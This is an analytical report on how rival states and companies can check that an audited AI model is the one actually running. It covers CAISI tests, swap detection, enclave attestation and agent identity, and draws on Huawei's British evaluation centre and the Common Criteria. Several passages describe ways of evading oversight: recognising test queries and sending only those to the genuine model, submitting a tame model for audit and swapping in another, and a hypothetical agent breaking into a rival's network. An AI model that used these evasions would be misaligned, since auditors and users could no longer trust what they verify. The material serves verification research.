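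### Who should believe a national tester?

The American government has little reason to suspect CAISI of favouring China, so it can take a bad result seriously. But it may need information that CAISI's tests cannot provide. According to Global Times, an Energy Department notice disclosed in October 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The stated reasons included data security and supply-chain risks. Testing a model on CAISI's own servers cannot show what DeepSeek's online service does with users' data, so the order must have relied at least partly on other evidence.

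The Chinese side has the most reason to discount CAISI's verdict, since its officials know that CAISI belongs to the same department that restricts China's access to advanced chips. DeepSeek can check some of the claims about its own model, but it can't learn American intentions from an accurate report on V4 Pro's weaknesses. The scores may reveal less about those intentions than the words "adversary AI", which South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) relayed to readers in Hong Kong.

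Third countries are in a better position, because they can download the same files and repeat many of the tests. But some of the largest gaps appeared on private benchmarks. CAISI kept its PortBench programming tasks secret so that developers could not train their models on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the scores. The hacking challenges are public, so a sceptical government could start with those. Allied institutes often help with testing, as Britain did with Kimi K3, though Beijing would hardly regard Britain as neutral.

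Publishing a model's weights does little to show whether its developer is security-seeking or expansionist, so it may not reassure a suspicious reader. A security-seeking developer might publish them so that anyone can look for problems, but an expansionist one might do so to gain customers and influence. The House Homeland Security Committee's report describes the practice as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent on Chinese technology.

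### What the two governments have agreed

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments discussed AI during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that this was their first dialogue on AI within their formal economic and trade consultations. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

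Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted his remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). If the two sides came to use the same tests, each could understand the other's results better. But exchanging practices does not require either side to hand over a model. Both would also have reasons to hold back their best tests, since a good test of hacking skill can teach people how to hack.

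The incident channel is meant to let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. Its value will depend on when a warning arrives. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network and Washington says that it escaped by accident. If China has already traced the attack, Washington would probably say this whether or not it was true. If the chance of it saying so were 95% after a real accident and 90% after a deliberate attack, the explanation would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. A warning sent before China noticed anything would be much better evidence of an accident. If the chance of such a warning were 60% after an accident and 5% after an attack, the ratio would be 12. These figures are illustrative. An attacker who already had what it wanted might also send an early warning as cover.

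Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

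The next day, back in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The House report on the dangers of Chinese models is dated the same day. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries had objected.

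Neither government has publicly agreed to let the other, or a joint auditor, inspect its AI companies. Bessent's proposed exchange concerns unreleased models, which a rival cannot download. Unless the two sides also agree on some form of access, each will have to rely on the other's account of how it tested these models and what it found.

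## Proving that the audited model is the one running

A certificate describes a model as an auditor found it on certain days. The counterpart, or an AI agent acting for it, deals with whatever model the operator is running now. If the operator has replaced the model since the audit, or submitted a safer one for inspection, the certificate may accurately describe a model other than the one running. Configuration drift, as Brundage and colleagues call it, can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

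Models change often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes more than four months of hourly checks on 189 access points run by ten providers. The checks found 37 suspected changes at 29 access points. When the researchers asked, the providers Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details, though Nebius AI said it made changes regularly. Many of the changes may have been routine maintenance, which an outsider cannot distinguish from a deliberate swap.

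Some sellers may not provide the model they name. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 in the code behind 187 research papers, most of them by authors in places such as China, where official access is restricted. They tested 24 access points sold by three of the resellers, and 11 failed a check that compares a model's answers with the named model's known response patterns. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Poor service can also cause such a gap, so the scores alone do not prove a swap. A Chinese institute that tested American models through a reseller could still badly underestimate them.

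### Can a tester notice a swap?

The easiest check would be to question the running model and compare its answers with the audited model's. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of doing this. One is to train software to recognise a model by its style. In earlier work, this method told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, but in the paper's tests it did no better than chance at telling a model from a compressed version of it, which a provider might run to save money. Asking the model its name does not help, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one.

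A statistical comparison of answers failed to detect a compressed model once the provider used it for only a fifth of them. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method was reliable against a determined provider.

A newer method does better if the tester has its own copy of the claimed model. In *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, the tester sends 200 prompts and uses its copy to calculate how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. An honest provider's settings can make all the replies somewhat more or less surprising, so the tester first corrects for any shift across the whole batch. It then flags the provider if too many replies still stand out. The 200 requests cost less than 16 cents.

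The researchers tried this on 26 access points they had reason to think were honest, and the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. They then simulated providers that used a substitute model for a tenth of the replies. The method caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, catching it 33% of the time in one test and never in another.

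In the 33% case, a provider that swaps models passes 67% of the time and an honest one at least 96.5% of the time, so an honest provider is less than 1.5 times as likely to pass as a swapping one. A rival might fear that the provider is running a version of the audited model with some extra training in hacking. In ordinary conversation, that version could be even harder to tell from the original than an earlier release is.

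A rival does not have a copy of a closed model, but it could watch for changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does this without the model's weights, by comparing the first word or word fragment of the model's replies with those recorded earlier. An auditor could record the initial replies during the audit and give them to the rival, which could repeat the queries every day. But an operator that recognised the queries could keep the audited model running just to answer them.

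### An audit inside a sealed computer

Since questions from outside are not enough, several research groups have looked for evidence in the computer itself. Some processors can create an enclave, an isolated and encrypted area whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement, called an attestation, of what software is running in the enclave.

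Attestation relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from files. Changing one number in a model's weights produces a different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. An operator can therefore publish a model's hash to identify the model without revealing anything useful about its weights.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used these tools to build a prototype that links an audit to the model a user later meets. It works as follows:

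1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement that ties the key to a hash of the software.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect. The developer then encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts its test code and questions, so that only the enclave can open them.
3. The enclave runs the tests and produces one overall result. The chip signs a second statement, which binds the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.
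4. The enclave publishes this statement in a public log.
5. When the developer later loads a model for public use, a new enclave calculates the model's hash and stops if it differs from the one in the log.
6. A user sends an encrypted question. The answer comes back with a fresh signed statement that links the model, its audit result, the question and the answer.

The user has to check that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the enclave is running the expected software, and that the hashes match those in the log. None of these checks requires access to the model's weights.

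Such an enclave could also run a counterpart's secret tests without revealing the questions to the operator or the weights to the counterpart, who would then not have to trust an auditor to run them. The operator would presumably still insist that someone it trusted read the test code, in case the counterpart had written it to smuggle out information about the model. If the enclave released only one overall result, the code could leak little.

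### What the prototype could handle

Schnabl and colleagues tested a small model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves run on ordinary processors with limited memory, so the researchers had to compress the model. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with the uncompressed model running on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs AI models.

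| | Compressed model in the enclave | Full model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a general-knowledge test (MMLU) | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Similarity of its summaries to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Tokens (words or word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The paper's summary gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the prices in the table give a ratio of about 48. The lower figure matches the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining increase came from not using a GPU.

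Newer GPUs can create enclaves too. Cai and colleagues ran a similarly small model in an enclave on an Nvidia GPU, which reduced the model's output speed by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once. However, the largest models need many GPUs working together, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the GPU enclaves they considered did not support this.

One proposed workaround is to audit a compressed copy of a large model, with a signed statement that the copy came from the original. The operator could then offer the full model to users. This brings back some of the gap between the audited model and the running one. In the prototype, the compressed model got fewer exam questions right than the original. A compressed copy might likewise fail a hacking test that the full model would pass, leading a rival to underestimate the danger.

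Government testers have begun to use this kind of hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions a British pilot in which the AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

### How one agent could check another

Suppose an operator's agent finds a flaw in software that a rival also uses. Before sending the details to the rival's agent so that both companies can fix it, the agent must verify that the recipient is the audited agent and not a version that would exploit the flaw.

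*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an ID, which would combine a unique identifier with information such as certificates, test results and past incidents. Agents could exchange IDs before doing business, much as a browser checks a website's identity before opening a secure connection.

An agent that receives an ID has to establish four things: that nobody altered it on the way, that its claimed author wrote it, that it belongs to this particular copy of the system, and that the author deserves trust. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can establish the first two. Matching the ID to the right copy is harder. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) still listed the equivalent problem for certificates as an open question.

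One proposal, *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025), would include a hash of the model's parameters in the ID. But an impostor could copy the hash, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid credential while running a compromised model. The agent on the other side therefore needs an attestation as well. Putting several proposals together, it could make the following checks:

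1. It reads the other agent's Agent Card. According to *AI Identity* (2026), this is a public file used in Google's A2A system for communication between agents, and it lists an agent's name, address and skills. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) would add a certificate to it.
2. It follows the certificate to the audit's entry in a public log, and checks that the certificate has not expired and that nobody has revoked it.
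3. It sends a random number and asks for a new attestation that includes the number, so that the other agent cannot replay an old one. The system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) works this way.
4. It compares the hashes of the running model, its tools and its standing instructions with the approved ones.
5. It sends the details of the flaw only if everything matches.

Checking can be fast. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built an agent that proves it has run a particular safety filter. The enclave took about 100 milliseconds to produce each attestation, and a user could check one in 5 milliseconds. Running inside the enclave slowed the agent by 34% on average. When the researchers altered the filter's code, the attestation or the agent's replies, the check failed every time.

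That agent, though, got its answers from GPT-5.1 through an ordinary internet connection to the provider. The attestation could show which filter ran and how the agent called the model, but not which model the provider was running. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* notes that hardware attestation is unavailable for most models that companies offer through the cloud.

Checking the model is also not enough if the agent can acquire new tools afterwards. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a system that would refuse to run an agent whose model, tools or instructions differed from the approved versions. So far the system exists only as a simulation without signed reports. It checks each request only on arrival, so it would miss an agent that changed later.

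A counterpart might also want proof of what an agent did after it passed the checks. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a small experiment that links the record of an outcome to the version of the model that was running. If the rival's agent promised to keep the flaw secret, the counterpart could later show which version had made the promise. It could not confirm this by running the model again, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

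### A genuine signature on a weak test

An attestation can prove that a particular model took a particular test, but not that the test was good. Jin and colleagues warn against treating proof that a filter ran as proof of safety. One of the filters they used caught only 54% of unsafe content. Its code also has to be public for the proof to work, so a malicious developer can practise getting around it.

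A certificate can be a bad sign. Chan, Wei and colleagues recount that TRUSTe, an American company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not check the policies at all. They cite evidence that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those without its certificate. On that evidence, the certificate had a likelihood ratio below 1, and an agent that automatically trusted certified websites would have done worse than one that ignored the certificates.

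Attestation also provides little evidence of what the operator intends. The honest auditor in the earlier example passes 90% of security-seeking operators and 20% of expansionist ones. If half of the expansionist operators that would have failed instead submit a safe model and later replace it with the dangerous one, the share of expansionist operators that pass rises to 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.60, and the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 4.5 to 1.5. These figures are illustrative.

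The ratio would return to 4.5 if the operators could use only the model they had submitted, but attestation does not force them to do that. An expansionist operator can run the tame model where its rival will encounter it and attack with the dangerous one from another building. Every attestation would be genuine, and the ratio would still be 1.5. Attestation can therefore help the rival decide whether to deal with a particular agent, but not whether to trust the operator behind it.

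### Whose chip signs the result?

The *Attestable Audits* prototype ran on a machine owned by Amazon, but a large AI operator may own its data centres and so have physical control of the hardware meant to verify its claims. Researchers have shown that physical access can weaken the protections of such hardware. Schnabl and colleagues include the enclave's software version in each attestation so that users can reject versions with known flaws, but this does not protect against a flaw that only the operator has found.

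The counterpart must also trust the hardware manufacturer, because anyone with the manufacturer's signing keys could produce false attestations. Cai and colleagues describe this as shifting trust from the provider to the hardware manufacturer. Two American AI companies might both accept an American chip maker, as long as it had no stake in either. A Chinese company would have to believe that the chip maker would refuse to help the American government deceive China. An American company would have the same doubt about attestations from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, which has been developing its own version of the technology.

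Other suppliers could also introduce a hidden weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the many companies in the supply chain that could do so. Most customers need not worry about this risk, but a state that fears another state has to consider it.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers and letting each reader decide which chip's signature to trust. A Chinese reader could then rely on a Huawei chip and an American reader on an Nvidia chip. But the operator would have to load its model onto both chips, and a flaw in either could leak the weights. An American company would probably hesitate to put its best model on a Chinese chip, just as it would hesitate to admit a Chinese inspector.

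*Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility of moving the power of approval from the chip maker to a verifier that both sides choose. This would deal with false signatures but not with a weakness built into the chip. The two sides could also build a data centre together in a neutral country and rerun some of each other's work there, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that agreeing on secure hardware might take years.

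*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case, to check how the chip is used. Several states could jointly control its rules. The design would have to be fully open to inspection and able to resist tampering by a government. Some open-source processors already exist and would be easier for a rival to inspect, but they are far slower than the best AI chips, so they would be a poor choice for running the models that the rival worries about most.

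## Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

Long before anyone tried to attest an AI model, inspectors had trouble proving that they had examined the right software. Britain spent a decade on this problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Its team held high-level British security clearance and studied Huawei's products and code. Huawei owned the centre and paid the team.

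Huawei came to prominence in Britain in 2004 by winning work on a major upgrade of BT's network. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015), Huawei later won contracts with Vodafone, EE, O2, TalkTalk, Virgin Media and Sky. The British government wanted to know whether Huawei, or the Chinese state acting through it, could use the company's equipment to spy on British networks or shut them down. The government had to make much the same judgment as an AI operator reading an audit of a rival, although Britain and Huawei were not competitors.

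### Who chose the inspectors and who paid them

The centre's staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying and cyber security agency, sponsored these clearances and could therefore veto any appointment. Andy Hopkins, who ran the centre until 2015, had spent 40 years at GCHQ before he joined Huawei.

In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee doubted that the centre's staff could be independent while Huawei employed them, and recommended that GCHQ employ them instead. Kim Darroch, the national security adviser, rejected this recommendation in a UK Government review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He accepted that the existing arrangement appeared to create conflicts of interest, but thought it was the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's code, products and engineers. Huawei's confidentiality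 agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have hindered outsiders. Darroch recommended that GCHQ lead the appointment of senior staff and that a new board oversee the centre.

The board first met in 2014. Its chair was Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security, who later ran the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments and British telecoms companies. The members tried to agree, but GCHQ had the final say. The NCSC also decided which products mattered to national security and approved the centre's yearly programme.

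Every year the accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's budget, staffing or reports. The British government paid for this check. The NCSC, rather than Ernst & Young, reviewed the quality of the centre's technical work.

In Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who wrote lenient reports. Huawei also paid its inspectors, but they needed a clearance from GCHQ to keep their jobs, and their reports became very critical. This is only one case, but it suggests that control over who becomes an inspector can matter more than who pays them.

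The arrangement also exposed Huawei to some risk, because the staff it paid could tell a foreign intelligence agency about a weakness in its products before telling Huawei. The centre normally reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected telecoms companies and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while British networks protected themselves. It did this in 2019, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*.

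Huawei's equipment was in use in 140 countries by 2013, and some of the flaws presumably existed outside Britain. A Chinese official could reasonably worry that GCHQ would exploit them.

### The code in Banbury and the software in the networks

The centre in Banbury inspected Huawei's source code, the form of software that programmers write and read. British networks ran binaries, which a compiler produces from source code for machines to run and which people can barely read. Huawei had built these binaries in China. If they did not match the source code, the inspectors might have spent months studying code that no British network used.

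A repeatable build solves this problem. The inspectors compile the source code they have read, using the same tools and settings as the manufacturer, and compare the result with the installed software. The two may differ, for example because the compiler inserts the date, but if the inspectors can explain every difference, they know that the installed software came from the code they read. The hashes used in hardware attestation can show that two machines run the same file, but can't show on their own what source code it came from.

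The board's reports describe how long this took:

| Date | Progress towards repeatable builds |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The centre's first attempt failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code |
| December 2016 | Huawei promised to supply all the code and the systems needed to build it |
| 2017 | Huawei sent the code again, and every new package contained more than before |
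| 2018 | The centre could rebuild one broadband product, but no British company could install that version because it did not fit their other software |
| 2019 | The centre verified eight builds |
| December 2020 | Huawei's promised start date for repeatable builds of all official releases for British telecoms companies |

Huawei sent the centre only part of the code because its delivery team had extracted just the code for the features that British companies had bought. That is an innocent reason, but the centre still could not rule out that the missing parts contained something important.

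The HCSEC Oversight Board knew about the missing code and the failure to repeat builds before it changed its verdict. Its report *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) discussed both problems, yet the summary said that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". A minister who read only the summary would have felt safer than the evidence justified.

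In the *Annual Report 2018*, the board said it could provide "only limited assurance", partly because it could not trace the installed software back to the code the centre had examined. The limited assurance reflected the limits of the inspection as well as the faults in Huawei's products, but The Independent's *Huawei poses security risk to UK telecoms network, British spies warn* treated it as an escalation after three reassuring reports.

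When the centre investigated why Huawei could not repeat its own builds, it found leftovers from earlier projects on the computers that assembled the software. It also found that some compilers could produce different results from the same code, and that components with the same version number differed significantly. The board's *Annual Report 2019* concluded that Huawei would do better to redesign the whole process than to keep fixing one product at a time.

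### Several hundred flaws

Once the centre looked closely at the quality of the code, it found what the board called "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. In 2018 the centre's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British telecoms companies. An attacker with enough access could have used some of them to read customers' traffic or stop a network from working. Most British networks had other protections that made such attacks harder.

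The inspectors compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. Both used OpenSSL, free software that encrypts communications and needs regular updates because attackers look for holes in it. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, from four releases. Huawei had cut this to six copies in the newer version, which still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

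Huawei's own rules required programmers to copy data with safe functions, which check that the data will fit in the available memory. The inspectors found places where a programmer had given an unsafe function a safe-sounding name. The board suspected that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". This was a kind of deception, but it was most likely aimed at Huawei's internal quality control.

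The NCSC learned a lot by choosing what to check. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei described its process for managing software components and presented evidence that it followed it. The NCSC then picked one component, OpenSSL, and had engineers search Huawei's live development database for it. The search showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including some with known flaws. An AI auditor shown a company's safety process could likewise ask for the records of a model the company had not prepared to discuss.

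Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering. The board called this a proposed budget for "as yet unspecified activities". In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks. Huawei fixed them on time, but the fix added a command that could switch off other protections.

The board used "limited assurance" to mean that it could not be confident of managing the risks from Huawei's equipment in the long term. Even this depended on the centre's work, because the British now understood the defects fairly well and the NCSC could tell Huawei how to fix them. That knowledge would not help much with new products. In 2019, for example, four British telecoms companies were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to study each one.

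### Could the inspectors have recognised a back door?

In both 2019 and 2020 the NCSC said it did not believe that the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference", and that it thought they came from poor engineering. The statement applied only to the defects the centre had found. Those defects could still do harm, because an attacker who discovers an accidental flaw can use it just as well as a planted one.

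Poor engineering also makes deliberate flaws harder to recognise. A programmer could disguise a back door, a secret way into a network, as one more mistake among hundreds. The table shows how much the inspectors would learn from finding no deliberate flaw. The likelihood ratio compares a supplier that planted nothing with one that planted a single flaw. The figures are illustrative and apply only if the inspectors never mistake an honest error for a planted one.

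| Chance of recognising a planted flaw in code the inspectors read | Likelihood ratio if they read the right code | Likelihood ratio if there is an even chance that the planted flaw is missing from the code they received |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.8 |

If the inspectors would recognise 90% of planted flaws, a repeatable build, which proves they have the right code, raises the likelihood ratio from 1.8 to 10. If the code is so untidy that they would recognise only 20%, the same proof adds almost nothing. Repeatable builds are therefore most valuable when the code is tidy enough for a deliberate flaw to stand out. Auditors of AI models may be closer to the 20% case, because nobody can yet read a model's weights as an engineer reads source code.

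### Huawei's reply

Guo Ping, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the 2019 findings confirmed that Huawei's equipment had no back doors and that its "front doors are always open" (Huawei, 2019).

Guo had good evidence that Huawei was open. Darroch had called its cooperation exemplary after some early problems, and in 2018 the board said that Huawei had provided access and information when asked. One exception was in 2016, when Huawei rejected a report by the centre on many of the same faults in Huawei's build process. The board later concluded that the centre had been right.

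His claim about back doors went further than the board had. The NCSC had said that the known defects did not come from state interference, but it had not ruled out back doors in Huawei's products. At the time, it could not even confirm that the centre had read the code behind the installed software.

Some outsiders thought the centre was holding Huawei to an unfair standard. The American programmer John Gilmore (2020), in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, argued that the inspectors were finding "plenty of typical industry-wide security issues". The board judged Huawei against good industry practice, but the centre examined only Huawei's products, so its findings could not show whether a competitor's code was better. Huawei may have looked worse than other suppliers partly because it had let inspectors in. An AI company that admits thorough auditors could likewise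 look worse than competitors that do not.

### What London and Washington made of the findings

The NCSC told the board in 2019 that the centre's discovery of defects was "an indication of the model working properly", and it still thought the centre was the best way to manage the risk. In January 2020 the British government advised telecoms companies on how to limit their use of high-risk suppliers, but it did not tell them to remove Huawei's equipment. One condition for using that equipment was that the centre continue its work.

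The American law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), thought the same findings strengthened American officials' concerns about Huawei, even though the British did not blame the Chinese state. In May 2019, within about two months of the findings, the American government put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts trade with the companies it names. It is unclear whether the British evidence influenced that decision.

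The British and American governments could agree about Huawei's code and still disagree about Huawei. Britain already had Huawei equipment throughout its networks and had to decide how to manage the risk. American officials who feared that China might one day use Huawei against them had little reason to find it reassuring that the existing flaws were accidental. If anything, a careless supplier would give Chinese hackers more ways into a network.

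Inspectors also could not determine what China might later order Huawei to do. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Huawei's engineers could have been honest in 2019 and still received such an order in 2025, perhaps to put a harmful change into a routine update. The centre aimed to examine each important product at least every two years, so it might have caught the change, but possibly only after someone had used it. A clean inspection was equally likely whether Huawei would later obey such an order or refuse it, so its likelihood ratio on that question was 1.

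The Strategist's *Huawei*, published by an Australian think tank, drew a similar lesson from the first four reports. It credited the centre with making Huawei's products more secure, but said the reports showed how difficult it was to ensure that nobody would use the products to spy.

### How American chip rules ended the arrangement

American policy was already affecting Britain's view of Huawei before 2020. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so it was also placed on the Entity List and had trouble obtaining some of its testing tools. Conradi, Keogh and Santos (2020) note that the NCSC classed Huawei as high-risk partly because American trade restrictions could affect the quality of its products.

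The NCSC nevertheless thought it could manage the effects of the 2019 listing. As the law firm O'Melveny explains, the listing had left a gap that let Huawei buy some chips made outside the United States with American equipment. On 15 May 2020 the American government moved to close the gap. Huawei would have to redesign products around different chips, and the NCSC doubted that it and the centre could provide enough assurance about some of the redesigned products.

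On 14 July 2020 the British government banned telecoms companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December that year and told them to remove all existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027, according to Baker McKenzie. The MP Gillian Keegan wrote on her website that the government did this because US sanctions had made it "nearly impossible" to assure Huawei's long-term resilience in British 5G networks.

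Huawei tried to keep its customers. *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense* quotes the NCSC as saying that Huawei had offered to set aside enough equipment from its stockpiles to supply two British telecoms companies for five years. This would have eased the shortage but would not have helped inspectors judge redesigned products.

The timing fits the British government's official explanation, though it may also have wanted to please Washington. The NCSC had accepted Huawei's presence in January, knowing about hundreds of flaws, and changed its advice two months after the new American rule. The oversight board had no part in the decision. Ten years of inspection had first reassured the government and then alarmed it about Huawei's competence, but the published case for removal was based on American restrictions on Huawei's supply of chips.

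The centre continued working after the decision. In November 2020 the NCSC and Huawei moved it into a separate company that was not on the Entity List. The board's *Annual Report 2021* credited Huawei with fixing every vulnerability the centre had reported that year, though it found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering. The board also expected telecoms companies to submit far fewer new products. Huawei had promised repeatable builds for all its British telecoms customers from December 2020, the last month they could buy its 5G equipment.

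## Common Criteria: accepting another country's certificates

The Huawei centre spent ten years inspecting one company's products for one country. Few sellers could pay for such a centre everywhere they do business, and few governments could staff one. The Common Criteria, an international standard for checking the security of IT products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems, offer a cheaper alternative called mutual recognition, in which one country certifies a product and the others accept its certificate. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reported 36 participating countries in August 2025.

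If mutual recognition worked between rivals, an American auditor could certify an American AI system and China would accept the result without sending anyone to inspect the system.

### How a product earns a certificate

Suppose a company wants a certificate for its new firewall. It goes through four steps:

1. The company writes a security target. This document describes the firewall, the threats it should resist, the conditions under which customers will use it and the protections the company claims for it.
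2. The company specifies the evaluated configuration, meaning the exact version and settings that the certificate will cover.
3. The company hires a laboratory licensed by a national certifying body. The laboratory studies the design, runs tests and looks for ways to break in.
4. The certifying body, usually a government agency, supervises the laboratory, reviews its report and issues the certificate.

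The certificate shows that the firewall met its own security target in that configuration. It can become out of date if a customer installs an update or switches on a feature that the company left out of the target. Certificates stay on the international list for five years, during which most software changes many times.

The standard also has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). A higher level means the laboratory checked the claims more closely, but the claims may be no more ambitious.

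| Level | What the laboratory adds | Skill of the attacker the product should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Tests the product against its description | Basic |
| EAL2 | Studies the basic design and repeats some of the company's own tests | Basic |
| EAL3 | Checks how the company controls its development work | Basic |
| EAL4 | Examines source code | Slightly above basic |
| EAL5 | Examines a more rigorous description of the design | Moderate |
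| EAL6 | Examines a still more rigorous description, and all of the source code | High |
| EAL7 | Checks a mathematical proof about the design | High |

The attacker in the last column is usually an outsider, whereas with Huawei, Britain was worried about the manufacturer itself. The AI Assurance Levels suit that worry better, because at higher levels the auditors could withstand more deception by the company they inspect.

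### One lenient country can spoil the certificate

Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 countries that issue certificates, including the United States, Germany, India and Japan, and 13 that only accept them. Five more countries have since joined the second group. Britain moved from the first group to the second in 2019, when the NCSC stopped issuing certificates. The NCSC said that checking individual products was becoming less important to overall security, and that few British customers or developers wanted certificates.

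Sellers can choose which of the 18 issuing countries certifies their product, so one lenient country can weaken the certificates as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 17 countries pass 90% of sound products and 20% of unsound ones, while the eighteenth passes everything. If products were assigned to countries at random, a sound product would be about 3.7 times as likely to get a certificate as an unsound one. But if sellers can choose, those that fail elsewhere can go to the lenient country. Every product then gets a certificate, and the likelihood ratio falls from 3.7 to 1. A buyer could protect itself by checking which country issued the certificate, but under mutual recognition governments are supposed to treat all 18 alike.

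Members therefore inspect each other's certifying bodies. Under the Common Criteria (2004) procedure, at least two experts from other members follow a certification, visit the certifying body and write a report. Additional members can ask to send observers. The experts look mainly at how well the certifying body supervises its laboratories. This check is weaker than the back-checks in Gujarat, where a second engineer repeated the measurement.

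Members also limited which certificates they have to accept. Under the original arrangement of May 2000, they recognised certificates up to EAL4. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a new arrangement replaced it on 8 September 2014 and lowered the general limit to EAL2. A country can still issue a certificate at EAL5, but Common Criteria's *Certified Products* says that other members need only treat it as EAL2.

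Members recognise certificates above EAL2, up to EAL4, only if the product meets a collaborative protection profile, a shared list of requirements and tests for one type of product, such as disk encryption. Groups of experts from several countries write these profiles. Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* records that in 2012 all the members liked the idea of these profiles because they expected it to make results repeatable and comparable, but two opposed the EAL2 limit for all other products.

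Unless a shared profile requires more, mutual recognition stops two levels below the one at which laboratories start examining source code. Britain learned most about Huawei by reading its code, and members are least willing to leave that kind of inspection to each other. A smaller group of European countries, which were already close allies with experienced laboratories, has recognised each other's certificates for smart cards at the highest levels.

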